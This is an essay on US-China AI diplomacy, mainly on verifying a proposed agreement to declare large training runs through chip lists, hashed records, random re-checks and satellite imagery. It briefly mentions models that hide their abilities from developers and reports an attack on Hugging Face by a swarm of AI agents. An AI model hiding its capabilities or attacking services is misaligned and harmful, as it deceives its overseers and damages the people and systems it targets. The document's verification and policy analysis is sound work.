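Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States called it an accident caused by faulty maps. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin did not speak until a week after the bombing.

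In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and the American ambassador's calls again went unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries got their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the American defence secretary's call. His ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

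The equipment worked in these cases. Chinese officials may have had no authority to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and silence was also a way of showing anger. Some Chinese strategists have also long objected that crisis hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer. A Chinese officer who wants American planes to leave therefore has less reason to value a hotline than an American who wants to prevent a collision.

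An AI channel could avoid part of this problem. The earlier lines needed someone in Beijing to pick up and speak for the government, whereas the recipient of a written alert only has to read it and pass it to people who can protect their computers. Both countries also have AI developers whose models could cause an accident abroad, so Chinese officials may see more benefit in an AI channel than in a line used mainly to discuss American patrols. However, alerts about AI may have to travel much faster. Lim and Kok describe the July attack on Hugging Face as the work of a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, and a swarm like that could do a great deal of damage while officials waited for permission to send a message.

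Diplomats call arrangements of this kind confidence-building measures. They reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. In 2021 two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggested several for military AI, including an agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near another country's forces. It would follow the example of a 1972 American-Soviet agreement on encounters between warships. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop that listed crisis hotlines, the sharing of incidents, and joint exercises in which experts try to make models misbehave.

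The 2026 dialogue covers the hotline, the incident reports and a modest version of the testing work. The governments have not announced any joint exercises or rules for encounters between autonomous weapons. Kyle Chan, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, suggests starting with limited technical exchange, which would suit the pre-release model testing in Bessent's plan. Specialists could begin this exchange before their leaders define what counts as an incident.

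Some tests would be safer to share than others. A method for detecting when a model hides its abilities from its developers would help both countries and reveal little about either one's best system, but a difficult set of hacking exercises would show the other country what to train its next model to do.

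## A proposed agreement to declare large AI training runs

Declaring a planned training run would give notice before an AI system existed, whereas the alerts that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would come after a system had caused trouble. In August 2026 Daley set out what an agreement between the two countries to declare such runs would require. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on listed types of chip. A run above that threshold would break the agreement unless its owner had declared it and accepted monitoring.

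Each country would warn the other of what it was about to build, but neither would have to stop building anything. Daley considers this weaker than a cap on capability but still useful. It could spare both countries an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise. He treats the two-country agreement as a test case, because a working agreement would also need to include the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

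### From the chip list to the response

Each government would first list its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors could start visiting data centres to count the chips almost immediately, using current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

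A developer planning a run above the threshold would declare it. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters (groups of linked chips) to keep records that reveal any later tampering. A secretariat run by both countries would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with the chip lists and other evidence. It could also recheck samples of the recorded work under schemes that engineers have proposed.

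If the evidence conflicted, for example because a data centre used far more power than its declared work needed, the secretariat could request access under agreed rules. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, from closer inspection to the loss of access to each other's markets. All this would have to happen quickly because, as Daley points out, if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

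No existing law comes close to the proposed agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's threshold and an American reporting rule revoked in January 2025 both relied on developers' own figures. Neither created an independent technical way to check that the figures were right or that developers had reported every run.

### Testing a declaration without seeing the model

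A developer could prove what its chips did by handing over its code, data and model, but no company would give these to a rival country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the records without revealing their contents. The method relies on hashes, the short codes that Anthropic used to commit to findings about software flaws without publishing them.

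Suppose a company declares that a cluster spent a morning training a certain model. During the training, equipment at the data centre computed hashes of the code, the training data and the model at regular intervals, and the other country's inspectors received only the hashes. The inspectors later pick one minute of the morning at random, and the company sends the actual files for that minute to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the minute of training and compare the result with the next recorded version of the model. The inspectors learn only whether it matched.

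This resembles the neutron test that let American inspectors check a Soviet missile through its closed canister. The inspectors could measure neutrons with their own detector, but hashes are useful only if both sides trust the equipment that computes them. One option is to use security features that some leading AI chips already have. However, nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust an American designer such as Nvidia, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei.

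The other option is to put separate devices on the network cables. These can be much simpler than AI chips, so the two countries could make them together or take samples apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design. A device on every cable between a cluster and the outside world hashes all the data that enters or leaves. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the company a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that they receive only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose the result.

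A company could still run secret computations inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out without leaving a record. The design depends on inspectors also watching the building to ensure that no other connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design, and they acknowledge that a model's ordinary answers could carry some hidden information unless inspectors can reproduce those answers exactly.

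### What works now

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors must confirm both that the declared work was what the company said it was and that no large amount of computing went undeclared. The paper proposes six largely independent approaches to verification, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system. The table adds time estimates from Harack and colleagues.

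| Approach | What it relies on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Features inside AI chips** | Protected logs of what each chip did | Some exist; new ones would take several years to spread |
| **Network devices** | Records of data passing between chips | Perhaps several months of focused work for a simple device; a full system needs more research |
| **Sensors and re-running** | Power readings, plus repeats of declared work | Technical problems unsolved |
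| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff who report violations | Little preparation needed |
| **Interviews** | Inconsistencies between accounts | Little preparation needed |
| **National intelligence** | Spying and intercepted communications | Already in use |

The three approaches that rely on people are the most ready to use, but how well they will work is hardest to predict. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for years before one of its directors defected.

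The technical approaches could give stronger evidence, but determined cheats could probably defeat them until engineers have done much more work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings limit hidden computation only weakly on their own, but much more effectively when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this view despite assuming that developers will learn to spread training over many sites and that armed forces will use the same kinds of chip for secret work. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware methods, is less hopeful about controls built into chips. Meters that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become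 common, so if work began in 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari also warns that such controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by then.

These forecasts differ partly because network devices could work with chips already in use. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. That device would still be a long way from equipment that both governments trusted in every large data centre, and skilled testers would need to attack it before anyone relied on it.

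### Three hundred random checks

Re-running everything a large data centre does would take another data centre of the same size, but inspectors can expose widespread false records by re-running a small random sample. Suppose the records consist of a million equal segments and 1% of them are false. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a true segment, so the chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

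The chance of finding a false segment depends heavily on the share that are false, but hardly at all on the total number of segments, provided that total is much larger than 300. If 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that inspectors would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the segments at random after receiving the hashes, and that the company cannot change a record once it has sent the hash. It also assumes that re-running a segment always shows whether the record is true. But the same computation can give slightly different results on different hardware. If one true record in a thousand failed for this reason, an honest company would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Inspectors could tolerate small differences, but this could also let a dishonest company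 pass with some false records. A better solution is software that produces identical results every time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published components of this kind that apparently run only slightly slower.

The 95% applies only to records from listed chips, so the most important assumption is that every chip is on the list. If a country left off a tenth of its chips, even 300,000 perfect checks would reveal nothing about the unlisted ones. Inspectors at North Korea's frozen plutonium plants likewise could not detect activity at sites they weren't monitoring.

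### What outsiders can see for themselves

Finding unlisted chips is the weakest part of the proposed systems, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper reports that researchers using public sources had located the data centres that hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but that company and sales records linked 15.7 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Many of those probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into, so the figure is a rough upper limit on hidden capacity.

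New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and the equipment to produce them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, as Americans counted missiles leaving Votkinsk. They would need access to factories in both countries, since Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips by the end of March 2026.

Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study of a site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much an outsider can learn this way. Cottier and Bye start with the cooling equipment on the buildings. Its type, size and number indicate how much heat it can remove, and so roughly how much power the computers inside can use. The northern buildings look almost the same as the others but have far fewer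 cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left them out as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested which of the remaining buildings were running.

To estimate computing capacity from power, they had to infer which chips were inside. They used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

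With an estimate this wide, the United States could detect only a large lie. If China declared 10,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, the United States would have good reason to object, but the images could not show whether 60,000 or 120,000 was the right figure. They also can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Companies' announcements are not a reliable substitute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies. Local records can help. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expected one Horinger building to start operating in December, based on a Chinese government notice from September.

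Smaller sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that existing methods can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, although this figure comes from a single study. Sites of any size are harder to find when someone is hiding them. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a government that relies on secret methods may struggle to convince its allies, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile.

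### Why computation is an imperfect measure

The proposed agreement counts computation because people can measure it, whereas nobody can yet measure capability reliably. MIRI calls training computation a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for what a model can do. The proxy becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A developer could then train it without crossing a threshold that would catch it today.

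Daley also points out that reasoning models can solve harder problems when they use more computation to answer a question, so a system may become more capable without a new training run. He describes the threshold as a warning sign that governments can monitor, and expects that they will have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors might be able to prove that a training run stayed below a limit even if nobody knew whether the limit made the world safer.

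Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger can carry out 1.6 × 10²⁰ simple operations a second. If it worked on one training run at 40% of that speed, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in a little over four hours, 10²⁶ in about 18 days and 10²⁷ in about six months. Colossus 2, with about 14 times the capacity, could reach 10²⁶ in roughly 31 hours, so a secretariat that took a month to request access would be much too late.

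A lower threshold is also harder to check. In 100 days at the same pace, Horinger could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations. To disguise a run of 10²⁶ operations as other work, its owner would have to falsify about 18% of the records, and 20 random checks would have a 98% chance of finding a false one. A run of 10²⁴ would take up about 0.2% of the records, so inspectors would need about 1,650 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one.

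Negotiators would therefore face pressure to lower the threshold as methods improve and to raise it as training runs grow. The largest runs have doubled in size about every six months, according to a figure Ansari cites, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Some researchers have recommended raising the European threshold tenfold for this reason. Two countries would have to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would give the side that disliked the agreement a chance to reopen it.

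### How a better monitor can make agreement harder

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible if detecting violations requires less access than would endanger the monitored state. Daley argues that with AI, both levels of access will change, because improvements in monitoring can also make it more dangerous to that state.

Even routine records can reveal a lot. Monthly totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. These records, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, might indicate when the next model is due. The monitored state must also consider what its rival could learn from the same records in five years, with better AI to analyse them.

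The result is a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts access to its records, which leaves its rival in doubt. The politicians and officials who must approve the agreement cite that doubt and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Suppose access is scored from 0 to 10. The monitoring state needs at least level 5, and the monitored state can safely allow up to level 6, so they can agree. Better analysis then lets the monitoring state detect the same violations at level 4. But it also lets that state infer more secrets from each record, so the monitored state will now allow only level 3. The two states can no longer agree, even though monitoring has improved. If domestic opponents in the monitoring state then insist on more certainty, the level it needs rises and the gap grows.

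Some doubts will be sound and others will be excuses, as they were in the test-ban dispute over cavities. Daley expects that critics of a compute threshold could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that no agreement can work.

His main remedy is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information, a property he calls filterability. The equipment should collect only what the agreement requires, because a promise by inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough. The inspected country should also be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The neutral data centre and the optical splitter are attempts to do this. Vaynman and Volpe's analysis suggests that filterability matters so much for AI because the same data centre may serve hospitals, advertisers and the armed forces.

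Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that these methods would work against a hostile state. Filtering covers only the official channel, so an intelligence agency could combine the permitted answers with whatever it has learned elsewhere.

To deal with the political half of the loop, Daley suggests testing doubts in a controlled way. Both sides would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to test for. A trusted panel would then run the tests, keep the methods secret and publish how likely the system was to detect a violation. Seismologists did something similar before the comprehensive test ban, but it took them two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds, which could start unofficially. Companies might take part willingly, since AI developers asked in July 2026 for government work on tools to pace development.

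These measures would slow the loop but not end it. If a panel found that the system would detect 90% of violations, governments would still have to decide whether 90% was enough, and people who did not trust the panel would not accept the figure.

### Opening everything or stopping the work

Daley wants each side to learn as little as possible beyond whether the other is complying. The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for managing the arrival of very advanced AI, recommends almost the opposite. It would make nearly all of the leading developers' code, methods and experiments public at once. The models and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres. The plan would limit how much data could leave and publish a copy of whatever did. American and Chinese monitors would watch the sites, and anyone could pay to run experiments there.

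The plan gives other reasons for openness besides checking compliance. Thousands of outside researchers could look for mistakes in a company's safety claims, whereas a few officials would have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Developers would also have less reason to race for better methods if competitors could copy them immediately. And secrecy may protect those methods less than companies hope. The plan gives a very rough estimate that about 67% of new methods would leak under full openness, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded zone and officials edited their reports. The estimate falls to 14% only under the strictest version, which would stop researchers from leaving the site or communicating with outsiders.

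However, published methods would also help a secret project do more with fewer chips, so counting unlisted chips would matter more. The plan accepts this danger on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater one, and it would slow the discovery of new methods so that there was less to leak. Leading companies and much of the American government would probably reject it, as the plan acknowledges. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, so it is hard to imagine the company publishing the research itself.

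*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop most large training runs instead of having developers declare them. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper's two examples of open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, each took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. To address the weakness of compute thresholds, the treaty would also restrict research that could make small training runs more powerful.

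Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and could demand to visit suspicious sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Public researchers can reliably find only sites that are at least about 600 times larger than that limit. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory, on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers.

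In one respect a ban is easier to verify than a declaration, because inspectors would not need to understand a large training run to know that it was prohibited. But the draft treaty would require far more of governments than the declaration agreement would. The United States would give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could expose secrets and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The chip lists from the declaration agreement would be useful if governments later wanted a stricter one.

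### A state that expects to win

Daley concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest where there is none. A warning helps the side that might otherwise be surprised. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent and decisive would get little from declaring its training runs, and its rival would gain time to respond.

Suppose the leading state thinks secrecy gives it a 10% chance of a decisive victory that it values at 100. Without an agreement, it also faces a 5% chance of losing 100 to a surprise by its rival, and it expects to spend 10 on emergency responses to unforeseen developments. By joining, it would give up an expected gain of 10 and avoid expected losses of 15, so it should join. If it thinks its chance of victory is 30%, it would give up 30 to avoid the same 15, so it should refuse.

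The United States is more likely than China to refuse. Its largest data centre has about 14 times the capacity of China's Horinger data centre, and its leaders have said they intend to stay ahead. Chinese leaders would have more to gain from advance warning, although they might fear that a list of their chips would show the United States how well its export controls were working. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the AI race would itself be dangerous, which gives the leading country a reason to join only if its government believes them.

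The leader's willingness to join could also change quickly. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, a race becomes more decisive as the technology matures, so a state that would accept the agreement early might reject it later. The neutral data centre and the network devices could take years to prepare, so governments would have to start building them before knowing whether they would want to use them.
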